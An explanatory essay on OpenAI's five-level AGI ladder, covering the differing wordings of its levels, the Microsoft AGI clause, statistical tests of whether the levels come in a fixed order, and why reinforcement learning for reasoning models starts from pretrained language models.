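# The order of capabilities in OpenAI's five-level AGI ladder

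## What is OpenAI's five-level ladder, and how is it known?

OpenAI's five-level ladder is a scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the long-standing goal of the company behind ChatGPT. From lowest to highest, the levels are chatbots, which can hold a conversation; reasoners, which can solve problems; agents, which can take actions over a long period; innovators, which can contribute to inventions; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization. The company's leaders showed the ladder to their staff in July 2024, and the press reported it two days later.

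OpenAI has never published a full account of the scale. Outsiders know it from a chart that Bloomberg reproduced, a spokesperson's remarks to reporters, a few minutes of comments by the chief executive, Sam Altman, and press accounts of a paper that the company did not release. The wording of the levels differs between these sources, sometimes by enough to change what would count as reaching one. The sources also contain very little argument for the scale. In *How To Build The Future*, a Y Combinator interview published in November 2024, Altman called the ladder "our best guess roughly of the order of things" and went straight on to list the levels.

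OpenAI's definition of AGI is older than the ladder. Its charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, matching human performance isn't enough. A program that beat everyone at chess but could do nothing else would not qualify because its abilities are too narrow. Nor would a brilliant adviser that needed a person to carry out every step, because it lacks autonomy.

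### The technology behind the lower levels

The chatbots and reasoners on the ladder are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. It takes text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by picking a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge. Engineers have the model predict each next fragment of a very large body of text, and after each guess they adjust its parameters to make the true continuation a little more probable. The model learns grammar and the names of capital cities without being given rules or lists, because both help it predict the text.

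A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers change its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers, a method developers used to make chatbots helpful and polite. It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right.

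A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. The steps help because everything the model writes becomes part of its input. It can write down the result of a subtraction, for example, and use it three lines later instead of having to do all the work at once. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason through a long chain of thought before answering. Altman's later claim that OpenAI had reached Level 2 rests on o1.

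### The meeting of 9 July 2024

OpenAI's leaders presented the levels at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday, 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) reported this two days later. The full report, by Bloomberg's Rachel Metz with Shirin Ghaffary, also ran on the South African news site TechCentral. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the meeting to them and said executives had told employees that the company believed it was on Level 1 and on the cusp of Level 2.

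Leaders also demonstrated a research project that day involving GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. The company thought the project showed some new skills amounting to human-like reasoning. This detail is less well supported than the rest of the story, because it came from one person, who was not authorized to speak to the press and asked for anonymity. When the reporters asked the spokesperson about the demonstration, the spokesperson said only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities internally.

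A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) covered Bloomberg's story alongside a Reuters report on an OpenAI project named Strawberry, formerly Q*. The project aimed to build AI that could plan ahead and solve multi-step problems. That description fits the demonstration well, but Axios presented the project and the demonstration as separate news.

According to the Bloomberg report in TechCentral, executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI put the ladder together, and the company considered it a work in progress. It intended to collect feedback from employees, investors and its board, and might adjust the levels over time. It also planned to share the levels with investors and others outside the company, so the ladder was a way to communicate progress as well as to track it internally. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, the journalist Sharon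 Goldman (2024) concluded from this that a company on the verge of Level 2 looks neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead of them, though that is a guess about motive. The July reports mention no test that a system had to pass to move up a level, so only OpenAI could judge whether it was "on the cusp" of Level 2.

OpenAI made its next judgement within three months. On 1 October 2024, at DevDay, its conference for software developers, Altman listed the five levels and said that OpenAI had "clearly" reached Level 2 with o1. A commentator's video from the same week, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), includes the clip and tries to check the claim. Much of the evidence the commentator found was anecdotal. For instance, a mathematics professor had received a new and correct proof from a small version of o1 after 43 seconds of computation. Against the claim, the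 preview version of o1 scored 7.7 percent on SciCode, a benchmark of 80 research problems, some of them built on methods from Nobel Prize-winning studies. The commentator set that result aside, arguing that SciCode suited a Level 4 system better than a Level 2 one. Those scores are now out of date, but the ladder still has the difficulty they exposed, because anyone testing for "human-level problem-solving" must first decide which problems to use and which humans to compare the system with.

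### The wordings of the five levels

Another version of the ladder, and the hardest to access, is in an internal OpenAI paper titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which the magazine WIRED reported on in June 2025. WIRED had seen a September 2024 version of the paper and quoted its definitions of the two lowest levels. The table shows paraphrases of these definitions next to the chart, the fuller descriptions in Bloomberg's report, and Altman's brief explanations from November 2024.

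| Level | Chart, as given by Axios | Bloomberg's report, in TechCentral | Altman, to Y Combinator | Unpublished paper, as quoted by WIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | AI that can interact with people in conversational language | "these chatbots", with no further gloss | AI that uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner |
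| 2. Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Systems that do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools | "these reasoners", reached with o1 | AI that does more advanced tasks on request, including some that might take a trained expert an hour |
| 3. Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf | Systems that go off and do longer tasks, interact repeatedly with an environment, ask people for help when they need it, and work together | No definition quoted |
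| 4. Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | AI that can come up with new innovations | Something like a scientist, able to explore a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period and figure it out | No definition quoted |
| 5. Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same | The same kind of work "at the scale of a whole company"; Altman called this level "slightly amorphous" | No definition quoted |

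The descriptions of Level 2 differ the most. The chart names a kind of ability but doesn't specify how well a system must perform. Bloomberg's version sets an odd standard. A doctorate is a high bar, but "basic" problem-solving is a low one, and taking away the person's tools lowers it further, since a chemist can do much less without a computer or reference books. The unpublished paper defines Level 2 partly by the length of the task, with an hour of a trained expert's work as the example, and the definition doesn't mention reasoning. A system could qualify by drafting a competent contract or repairing software, whether or not anyone would call that reasoning.

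The change affects how the levels relate to one another. On the chart, chatbots, reasoners and agents differ in kind, since they talk, solve and act respectively. When the paper's Level 2 is placed next to Bloomberg's Level 3, the two levels begin to look like points on a scale of duration, from an hour to several days. On such a scale, agents would come after reasoners because long tasks are harder to sustain than short ones. If the levels are instead different kinds of ability, their order needs an argument. The duration scale is an inference from the wordings, and the two figures measure different things. The hour is the time a human expert would need, while the several days are the time the AI spends working. Depending on its speed and ability, an AI might finish a week of expert work in twenty minutes or spend three days on a trivial task.

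The descriptions of Level 4 also differ in how much they require. A program that searches the literature for an engineer arguably meets "aid in invention." Coming up with innovations is harder, and Altman's scientist does something harder still, investigating a poorly understood problem for a long time and working it out. People who disagree about whether AI has reached Level 4 may be relying on descriptions from different columns of the table.

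The wording of Level 5 barely changes throughout, but its meaning is still unclear. Altman describes it as an extension of the level below, with an organization doing what an innovator does at the scale of a company, while the chart doesn't link the two levels. An AI that ran a haulage firm efficiently and never invented anything would meet the chart's wording but might well fall short of Altman's.

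### Why OpenAI wanted levels

Altman said at DevDay that OpenAI had the levels "because the word AGI has become so overloaded". In the clip included in *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’*, he recalled that the company used to ask whether each system it finished was AGI, and that the answer used to be easy. A robotic hand or a program that played the video game Dota did some things well but was obviously not AGI. With newer models it had become harder to say no, so OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI as one general thing. He gave Y Combinator the same reason a few weeks later, adding that people meant all kinds of different things by the word. According to WIRED, the unpublished paper avoided a single definition of AGI for a similar reason, that the term was too vague and too binary, and described a spectrum of capabilities instead.

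OpenAI's usage supports his point. The charter requires AGI to be autonomous and better than humans at most valuable work. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy or work. A system that could out-think any expert but only answer questions would meet the second definition but not the charter's. A third definition, based on profit, was reportedly in a contract with Microsoft.

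A scale can get round this problem, since people who disagree about what counts as AGI may still agree about the stages before it. But OpenAI's ladder does not show where AGI is. Goldman noticed at once that the term appears on none of the five levels, and that a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would announce AGI at Level 5, at Level 4, or at some Level 6 not yet on the chart. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is missing too. Altman said at DevDay that o1 did not feel like AGI "in a few important ways", and that a model one step further on, at Level 3, would feel "surprisingly capable". His remarks suggest only that AGI is somewhere above Level 2.

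Autonomy is the charter's leading condition, but it is hard to find on the chart. Axios pointed out that none of the five levels refers to AI acting on its own initiative, without human direction, and that the same was true of a five-level scheme from Google DeepMind. This is correct for the chart's short wordings. The fuller description of Level 3 weakens the point somewhat, because a system that works unattended for several days has a good deal of independence in how it does the job, though it still acts on behalf of a user who chooses the job. Axios also made the broader complaint that the industry might only be replacing one vague term with others, since "reasoning" could prove as difficult to specify as AGI. The differences between the table's columns suggest that this complaint was fair.

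### The Microsoft clause and the unpublished paper

OpenAI's definition of AGI was vague, but money depended on it. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from there. By the time of the ladder, OpenAI's description of its corporate structure let the board decide when the company had attained AGI, and excluded any such system from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. A declaration of AGI would therefore have denied Microsoft, one of the largest investors in the field, access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

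According to reports from the end of 2024, an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. This test has little to do with either the charter or the ladder. A narrow product with an enormous market might pass it, while a system capable of brilliant scientific work might fail if OpenAI gave it away.

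By mid-2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were quarrelling over AGI. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, a digest of reporting by Ars Technica and the Wall Street Journal, describes acrimonious negotiations over a contract worth more than $13 billion and reports that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

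WIRED reported on the paper during this dispute and gave two accounts of why OpenAI had withheld it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that the partnership with Microsoft had come up inside the company as a reason not to publish. They said that specific statements about what future AI could do might have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and that the possibility of declaring it gave OpenAI bargaining power. OpenAI rejected this account. Its spokesperson described the five levels as an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, and said the document was not a scientific research paper.

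Both accounts could be true, since a document can be scientifically thin and commercially awkward. Neither comes from a named, disinterested source. The critics were anonymous, and the company was in the middle of a negotiation. The reported profit test counts somewhat against the critics, because no list of abilities could have settled whether a system was able to earn $100 billion. But OpenAI's public position was that its board would decide, and if the board had declared AGI after the company's own researchers had published a ladder with three levels still to reach, it would have had to justify that decision. The paper's assessment of OpenAI's models could have been awkward in the same way. According to WIRED, the September 2024 version placed them mostly at Level 1, with some beginning to approach Level 2, while Altman told developers at the start of October that the company had clearly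 reached Level 2.

Conversely, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* asked whether the clause had prompted the ladder, since it gave someone an incentive to push the definition of AGI as far off as possible. A scale that ends with whole organizations does push it a long way, but it was Microsoft that had this incentive. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, or at least from credibly threatening to, and a demanding public ladder would have worked against that. OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep its largest backer calm, but the contract alone does not explain why it would design such a scale.

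The clause lost its force in two steps. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models made after AGI. Several terms still depended on the panel's verdict, including OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that those payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause was dead.

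If OpenAI withheld the paper because of its partnership with Microsoft, that reason has largely gone. OpenAI has still not published it, and the only public definitions of Levels 3, 4 and 5 are the few lines in the table.

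## What does it mean to say that the levels come in order?

Altman called the ladder "our best guess roughly of the order of things" but didn't say what kind of order he meant. The rest of his answer to Y Combinator suggests he meant the order in which the levels would arrive. He said that after the chatbots "there'd be level two that would come". A numbered scale can also suggest that the higher abilities depend on the lower ones, that each stage is harder to build than the last, or that each will matter more. OpenAI has not said which of these it intended, so these distinctions are an outsider's interpretation.

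### Four claims in one phrase

The simplest claim is that the levels will arrive in order, with the first agent appearing after the first reasoner, the first innovator after the first agent, and so on. A stronger claim is that each level requires the one before it, so nobody can build an agent that isn't also a reasoner. The order could also rank the levels by difficulty, meaning the money, computing power and new ideas each one takes, or by their effect on jobs, science and daily life once they exist.

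Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. Suppose that agents are easier to build than reasoners and don't need much reasoning, but every large laboratory works on reasoning first. Suppose also that reasoners transform medicine, while agents are used mostly to book travel. Agents would then arrive after reasoners, as forecast, but the order would be wrong in the other three respects.

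The order of difficulty can also differ from the other orders. Innovators might be harder to build than agents but still arrive first if developers spent ten times as much on them. They might not need the ability to act for days at a time, and if they worked only in a few narrow fields, they might affect fewer people than agents do. The order of effect can differ too. AI that ran haulage firms and supermarkets could change the economy more than AI that discovered new materials, even if it was easier to build, arrived sooner and never invented anything.

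The claim about prerequisites is harder to separate from the others. If every AI organization must also be an agent, organizations can't arrive before agents or be easier to build, because anyone who builds an organization has also built an agent. The forecast and the ranking by difficulty can then fail only through a tie, which would happen if copies of an agent could run a company together from the day the first agent worked, without further development. If the law went on requiring human directors, agents might also have more effect than AI organizations, but the prerequisite would still hold. The claim about prerequisites is therefore the most demanding of the four, and seeing the levels arrive in order isn't enough to establish it.

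Altman has talked about difficulty as well as dates. He told Y Combinator that he had expected the jump from Level 2 to Level 3 to happen quickly, but the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 to be much harder and need "some medium-sized or larger new ideas". He then partly took this back. At a recent programming event built around o1, a start-up called Camfer had made a system that improved an airfoil design step by step, from one that wouldn't fly to one with a competitive amount of lift. The interviewer, Garry Tan, said this sounded like Level 4. Altman replied that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that people could get a huge amount of innovation out of current models by using them creatively.

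OpenAI was claiming only Level 2 at the time. If the airfoil counts as Level 4 work, something like Level 4 appeared before Level 3, and Altman accepted this in the same interview where he gave the order. The airfoil qualifies only under the loosest wording of Level 4, "AI that can aid in invention", because the model relied on design software that Camfer had already built.

Axios compared the ladder to the scales that engineers use for self-driving vehicles. The best known of these, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person reasonably could. The document states that these levels imply no hierarchy of "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment".

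Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed courses are Level 4 driving systems, and they have existed for decades. A Level 3 car may hand the driving back to a person, but it is much harder to build than a shuttle if it has to cope with open roads and bad weather. The level depends on how the person and the machine divide the work, not on how difficult the surroundings are. OpenAI's Level 3 also leaves out the difficulty of the surroundings. An agent would meet the description whether it spent several days filing invoices in one tidy program or managing a building site.

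### What a strict order rules out

Applied to all five levels, the claim about prerequisites gives a strict order, in which a system at any level also has every ability at the levels below it. If a system either has or lacks each of five abilities, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible combinations. A strict order permits only six of them: none of the abilities, only the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. If the abilities arrive one at a time, they can do so in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sequences, and a strict order permits only one.

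The right sequence doesn't prove a strict order, however. If the first chatbot, the first reasoner and the first agent appeared in the predicted sequence, and a year later a company started selling a cheap agent that reasons badly, that agent would show that the strict order is false even though the forecast came true.

Social scientists test this kind of claim with a method that Louis Guttman introduced in the 1940s. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one, so all of a person's answers can be reconstructed from their total score. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (Van Schuur, 2003) illustrates this with an invented survey of 100 people and six political activities. The two people who have run for office have also campaigned, attended a party meeting and voted in three kinds of election. Fifty people have done none of these things.

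The method also can't establish that one level is a prerequisite for another. Nobody has to vote for a sheriff before running for office. The survey answers could line up in order simply because people who are keen on politics do more of everything. A table of AI systems could line up for a similar reason, because systems with more general capability do more of everything.

Real data rarely fit perfectly, so researchers count the misfits. The five AI systems in this table are invented, and a 1 means the system has the ability.

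| System | Chatbot | Reasoner | Agent | Innovator | Organization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Only system C breaks the order, since it can converse and act but can't reason. Its total is 2, so in a strict order it would be a chatbot and a reasoner. The 0 under "Reasoner" and the 1 under "Agent" are therefore errors. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the share of entries that are errors, or 1 − 2/25 = 0.92. Douglas Coleman of the University of Toledo, quoted in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, gives 0.90 as the minimum for an acceptable scale, so the table passes.

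It passes too easily, because someone who ignored the order and guessed the more common answer in each column would get 20 of the 25 entries right, a score of 0.80. That score is high largely because every system is a chatbot and none is an organization. The order adds 0.12, which is 60 percent of the remaining 0.20. In *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a handout from California State University, Northridge, ten people answer five questions, with 5 errors in 50 entries. The coefficient is lower, at 0.90, but guessing would score only 0.60, so the scale closes 75 percent of the gap and is better evidence of an order. *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) proposes two more careful ways to estimate how much of a coefficient is due to chance.

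A worse problem with the invented table is that its coefficient is 0.92 whether "Reasoner" or "Agent" comes first. Swapping the two columns makes system C fit perfectly and system B the misfit, again with two errors. A table can therefore have a high coefficient without giving any evidence about the order of two neighbouring levels.

Researchers disagree about how to treat a misfit like C. According to van Schuur, some take misfits to be systematic and add another dimension to explain them. Others put them down to chance. In a model devised by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, ability makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. In the simplest version, a subject of ability *a* passes a test of difficulty *d* with probability

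p = e^(a − d) / (1 + e^(a − d)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of passing is 0.5. One unit more ability raises it to 0.73, and one unit less lowers it to 0.27. A system will sometimes pass the harder of two tests and fail the easier one, but the tests still have a fixed ranking. In a looser version of the model, tests also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones, and then the ranking can change with ability. Reasoning might be easier than acting for weak AI systems and harder for strong ones, and then no single order would be right for all of them.

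### How the bar changes the order

Before any of this can begin, someone has to decide what counts as a 1 in the table. The levels are worded differently enough that this decision determines which level comes first.

Suppose, using invented dates, that AI first works alone for an hour in 2025 and for several days in 2028. It first makes a useful contribution to an invention in 2026, and first works out a poorly understood phenomenon by itself in 2029. Whether agents or innovators come first then depends on how high the bar for each level is set, even though the technology is the same. With low bars for both, agents arrive in 2025 and innovators in 2026. If the bar for agents rises to several days, innovators still arrive in 2026, but agents don't arrive until 2028. If the bar for innovators rises too, agents arrive in 2028 and innovators in 2029.

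In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast put at least a year between two achievements that could each count as reaching Level 4.

The bar for agents can be raised or lowered just as easily. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that the company's agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Altman's description of Level 3 allows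 for this up to a point, since his agents ask people for help when they need it. Someone who thinks an agent should work unattended for days would want a much lower rate of intervention.

Carmakers have the same difficulty. SAE International accepts that no set of tests can conclusively establish a driving system's level, and it has the manufacturer assign the level based on what it designed the system to do. OpenAI also assigns its own levels, but it presents them as achievements, so outsiders can dispute them in a way that they can't dispute what a carmaker intended.

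### When the definitions guarantee the order

One way to secure the order is to define every level by the same quantity, such as task length. The unpublished OpenAI paper seems to have partly done this by using hour-long expert tasks at Level 2, but it is not publicly known whether it also used task length for the higher levels.

Suppose that it did, and that the levels stood for tasks of an hour, a week, a year and so on. Any system that could handle week-long tasks would also pass the test for an hour, so only the six permitted profiles could occur. As long as the longest manageable task grew gradually, the levels would have to arrive in sequence. The order would be true only in the sense that a child reaches a height of one metre before a metre and a half, and we could not infer from it whether acting depends on reasoning.

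Other people have built scales of this kind openly. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposed grading AI systems by how long human experts get for each task. A "t-AGI" outperforms most experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t. A one-second AGI recognizes objects in images and answers trivia questions, while a one-minute AGI answers questions about short passages of text. The evaluation group METR turned the idea into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed human professionals on software tasks and found the length of task that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week would require 5.3 doublings, or a little over three years.

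OpenAI now also describes progress by the length of the tasks AI can do. In November 2025 it wrote that AI had gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and that it expected systems that could do days or weeks of work soon. Ten months later it claimed that AI could do tasks that take a few days. That is much faster than METR's older trend, but OpenAI's two statements concern different kinds of work and aren't based on a common test. OpenAI also said it did not know how to think about systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. A firm with 500 employees does five centuries of work every year, so a scale of task length could extend as far as Level 5.

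Even on such a scale, the order is only almost guaranteed. METR's measure requires success only half the time, and Ngo's definition requires it only on most tasks, so a system could finish a week-long programming project and still fail at some job that takes a person ten minutes. The order holds for average performance, but it fails when a system's abilities are very uneven.

The chart that OpenAI showed its staff doesn't guarantee that the levels come in order, because its wording allows a system to have one kind of ability without another. The chart's order could therefore turn out to be false, which also makes it more informative than an order that is true by definition. Altman's descriptions build in part of the order. His innovator, at Level 4, investigates a phenomenon "over like a long period of time", which requires some of the endurance of Level 3, and his Level 5 includes Level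 4 by definition.

### Manheim's objection

The most direct criticism of the order came soon after the press reported the ladder, when the risk researcher David Manheim argued in *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* (2024) that the scale was badly named and badly ordered.

Manheim's complaint about the name was that the higher levels describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg had reported the scale as one of "human-level" AI. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superior because they are faster, because they think better, or because they combine many smaller intelligences. Manheim thought that even a reasoner would arguably qualify on speed, since it would solve a specialist's problems far faster than the specialist. An innovator might qualify on quality, and an organization qualifies as a combination of many intelligences. OpenAI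 could reply that it meant systems no more capable than human inventors and human companies. In that case, Manheim wrote, the levels are "conceptually distinct possible applications, pathways, or outcomes" rather than levels.

Using the levels to track progress implies that OpenAI knows what each stage requires and has a roadmap in which the stages occur in sequence, and he doubted both. Many people act competently on others' behalf without being able to solve the problems that someone with a doctorate can, and many organizations run grocery stores, taxi companies or factories without employing anyone with a doctorate. Developers were already working on agents meant to do several days of human work without specific supervision. These agents were failing partly because of the underlying models and partly because the structures around the models needed improvement, so he was unsure whether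 effective innovation or independent work would come first.

Manheim concluded that nobody could tell where GPT-5, then unreleased, would fall. It might reach Level 3 but not Level 2, as an agent without the reasoning of a PhD; Level 4 but not Level 3, as an innovator unable to work independently for several days; or Level 5 but not Level 4, as an organization that cannot innovate. He allowed that OpenAI's full system might answer these objections, but thought the levels were more likely a marketing technique to make the company's progress look predictable.

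The argument against a strict order is strong. Twenty-two of the 26 profiles that a strict order forbids contain at least one of Manheim's three gaps. The other four belong to systems that have some of the higher abilities, in the right order, but can't hold a conversation.

His human examples are weaker than they look, though. A taxi dispatcher without a degree still solves problems all day, so the example shows that acting requires less than doctoral-level reasoning, which is Bloomberg's bar for Level 2, not that it requires none. The people who run a grocery store also have language, common sense and the ability to work for days on end, whether or not the job requires all of them. An AI system might have to acquire these separately.

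Readers who commented on the post suggested different connections between the levels. One thought Levels 3 and 5 were closely linked and Levels 2 and 4 a little less so, and expected the levels in each pair to arrive close together. This reader also thought language models' abilities were too uneven for a human scale, since a model might reason like a six-year-old or a fourteen-year-old, depending on the context, while holding more expert facts in memory than any person ever has. In another comment, a reader reversed one of the dependencies, suggesting that reasoning about unfamiliar problems may require a system to act like an agent, in which case the reasoning and agent levels would become one.

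The suggested pairs can be combined into an alternative to the ladder. Suppose chatbots come first and two tracks then run side by side, one from reasoners to innovators and the other from agents to organizations. This would permit ten profiles, compared with the ladder's six, and six sequences, compared with the ladder's one. OpenAI's order is one of those six sequences, so seeing the levels arrive in that order would not show that the ladder was right and the two tracks wrong.

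### Whether a rough order is enough

The best reply to Manheim is that Altman never claimed a strict order. He offered a "best guess" and said "roughly". A rough forecast only has to be right about the typical order, so a single exception, such as a system that acts without reasoning, doesn't refute it.

The order in which infants learn to move is a useful comparison. *Intra-Individual Variability in Gross Motor Development in Healthy Full-Term Infants* cites a World Health Organization study in five countries, in which about 90 percent of healthy babies reached the main milestones of movement in the same sequence, but 4.3 percent never crawled. According to *Can Clinical Assessment of Postural Control Explain Locomotive Body Function*, some checklists have dropped crawling because babies start at varying ages and observations of it are inconsistent across cultures. This led to the conclusion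 that crawling is "not essential for development". A doctor can still use the typical sequence, as long as it isn't taken to mean that a baby who hasn't crawled won't walk.

The reply makes the ladder easier to defend but less useful. If the order is only typical, a system that has reached Level 3 may not be able to do everything at Level 2, and AI organizations (Level 5) could be close even if there are no innovators (Level 4) yet. That may not matter to investors who want a general sense of direction, but a government that waited for Level 4 before preparing for Level 5 would be taking a risk.

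A typical order is also hard to check. Doctors know the usual sequence for babies because they have watched a great many of them, whereas each level of AI arrives for the first time only once. Different developers' histories are not independent cases, because developers copy one another's methods. By November 2024, Altman considered the first two levels reached. The remaining three could arrive one at a time in only six orders, so a random guess would have had a one-in-six chance of matching OpenAI's forecast.

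## Why do reasoners come after chatbots?

OpenAI has published no argument for putting reasoners second. At a T-Mobile event in September 2024, Altman said that o1 was taking the company from Level 1 to the beginning of Level 2 and that the move "took a while", but he didn't explain the order in the remarks reported in Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*. Comments by the researchers who built o1, together with later experiments elsewhere, suggest a technical reason. Reinforcement learning can only improve a model that already succeeds sometimes, and for problems posed in ordinary language, pretraining is the practical way to get such a model. But a pretrained model doesn't have to be a chatbot, so this reason doesn't quite support the order of the levels.

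### How OpenAI trained o1

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when it got stuck. Its scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. GPT-4o, the company's main chatbot model at the time, solved 12 percent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each.

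OpenAI gave few details of the training, but three of the researchers discussed the idea behind it in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman said language models had always appealed to him because people can give them all kinds of problems as text. The team thought it had found a way to do reinforcement learning on this general interface, a combination OpenAI had been pursuing since its early years.

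Brown thought the field had been slow to see the value of training on huge amounts of data, partly because many researchers admired systems that learned from scratch. He pointed out that even AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built with reinforcement learning, first spent a long time learning from human play, and "that's really what got AlphaGo off the ground". He was talking about the field's history rather than the ladder, but his point also explains why a reasoner might need to start from a language model.

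### Why the starting point matters

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the desired behaviour has occurred at least once. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in 100 samples gives the training a signal about every 100 tries, and each success makes the next one more likely. A program that has learned nothing is in a very different position. If it picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing a given 20-token answer is

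(1/50,000)^20, or about 1 in 10^94.

Even if a trillion different answers counted as correct, the chance would be only about 1 in 10^82, and no computer will ever make 10^82 attempts.

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how the signal disappears. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

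advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one answer gets a reward of 1 and the other fifteen get 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to answer the question. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries will get at least one correct answer in about 15 percent of groups, which is enough for it to start improving. A model that writes random text would get none in the roughly 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek's main run produced.

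Other developers have had to choose their training problems with this in mind. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tried the method on a range of pretrained models and found that it failed when the problems were too hard for the model to make progress by exploring on its own. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that discards questions that provide no training signal and samples replacements. That change raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 42 to 50 percent. The same model had scored close to zero on AIME before any reinforcement learning, so a model can do very badly on the final test at first and still improve, as long as it sometimes solves the training problems.

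Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of the sampling argument in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one particular line from the film *Forrest Gump*, with no partial credit. All the models in this table come from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Chance of producing the line before training | Chance after training |
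|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest of the four models learned nothing, because it never produced the line. When the researchers first taught it the line from examples, raising its chance of producing the line to 42.8 percent, the same reinforcement learning raised that chance to 100 percent. They also suppressed the line in Qwen2-7B until its chance was zero, and reinforcement learning then failed. These changes to a single model are better evidence than the comparison between models, which differ in many other ways.

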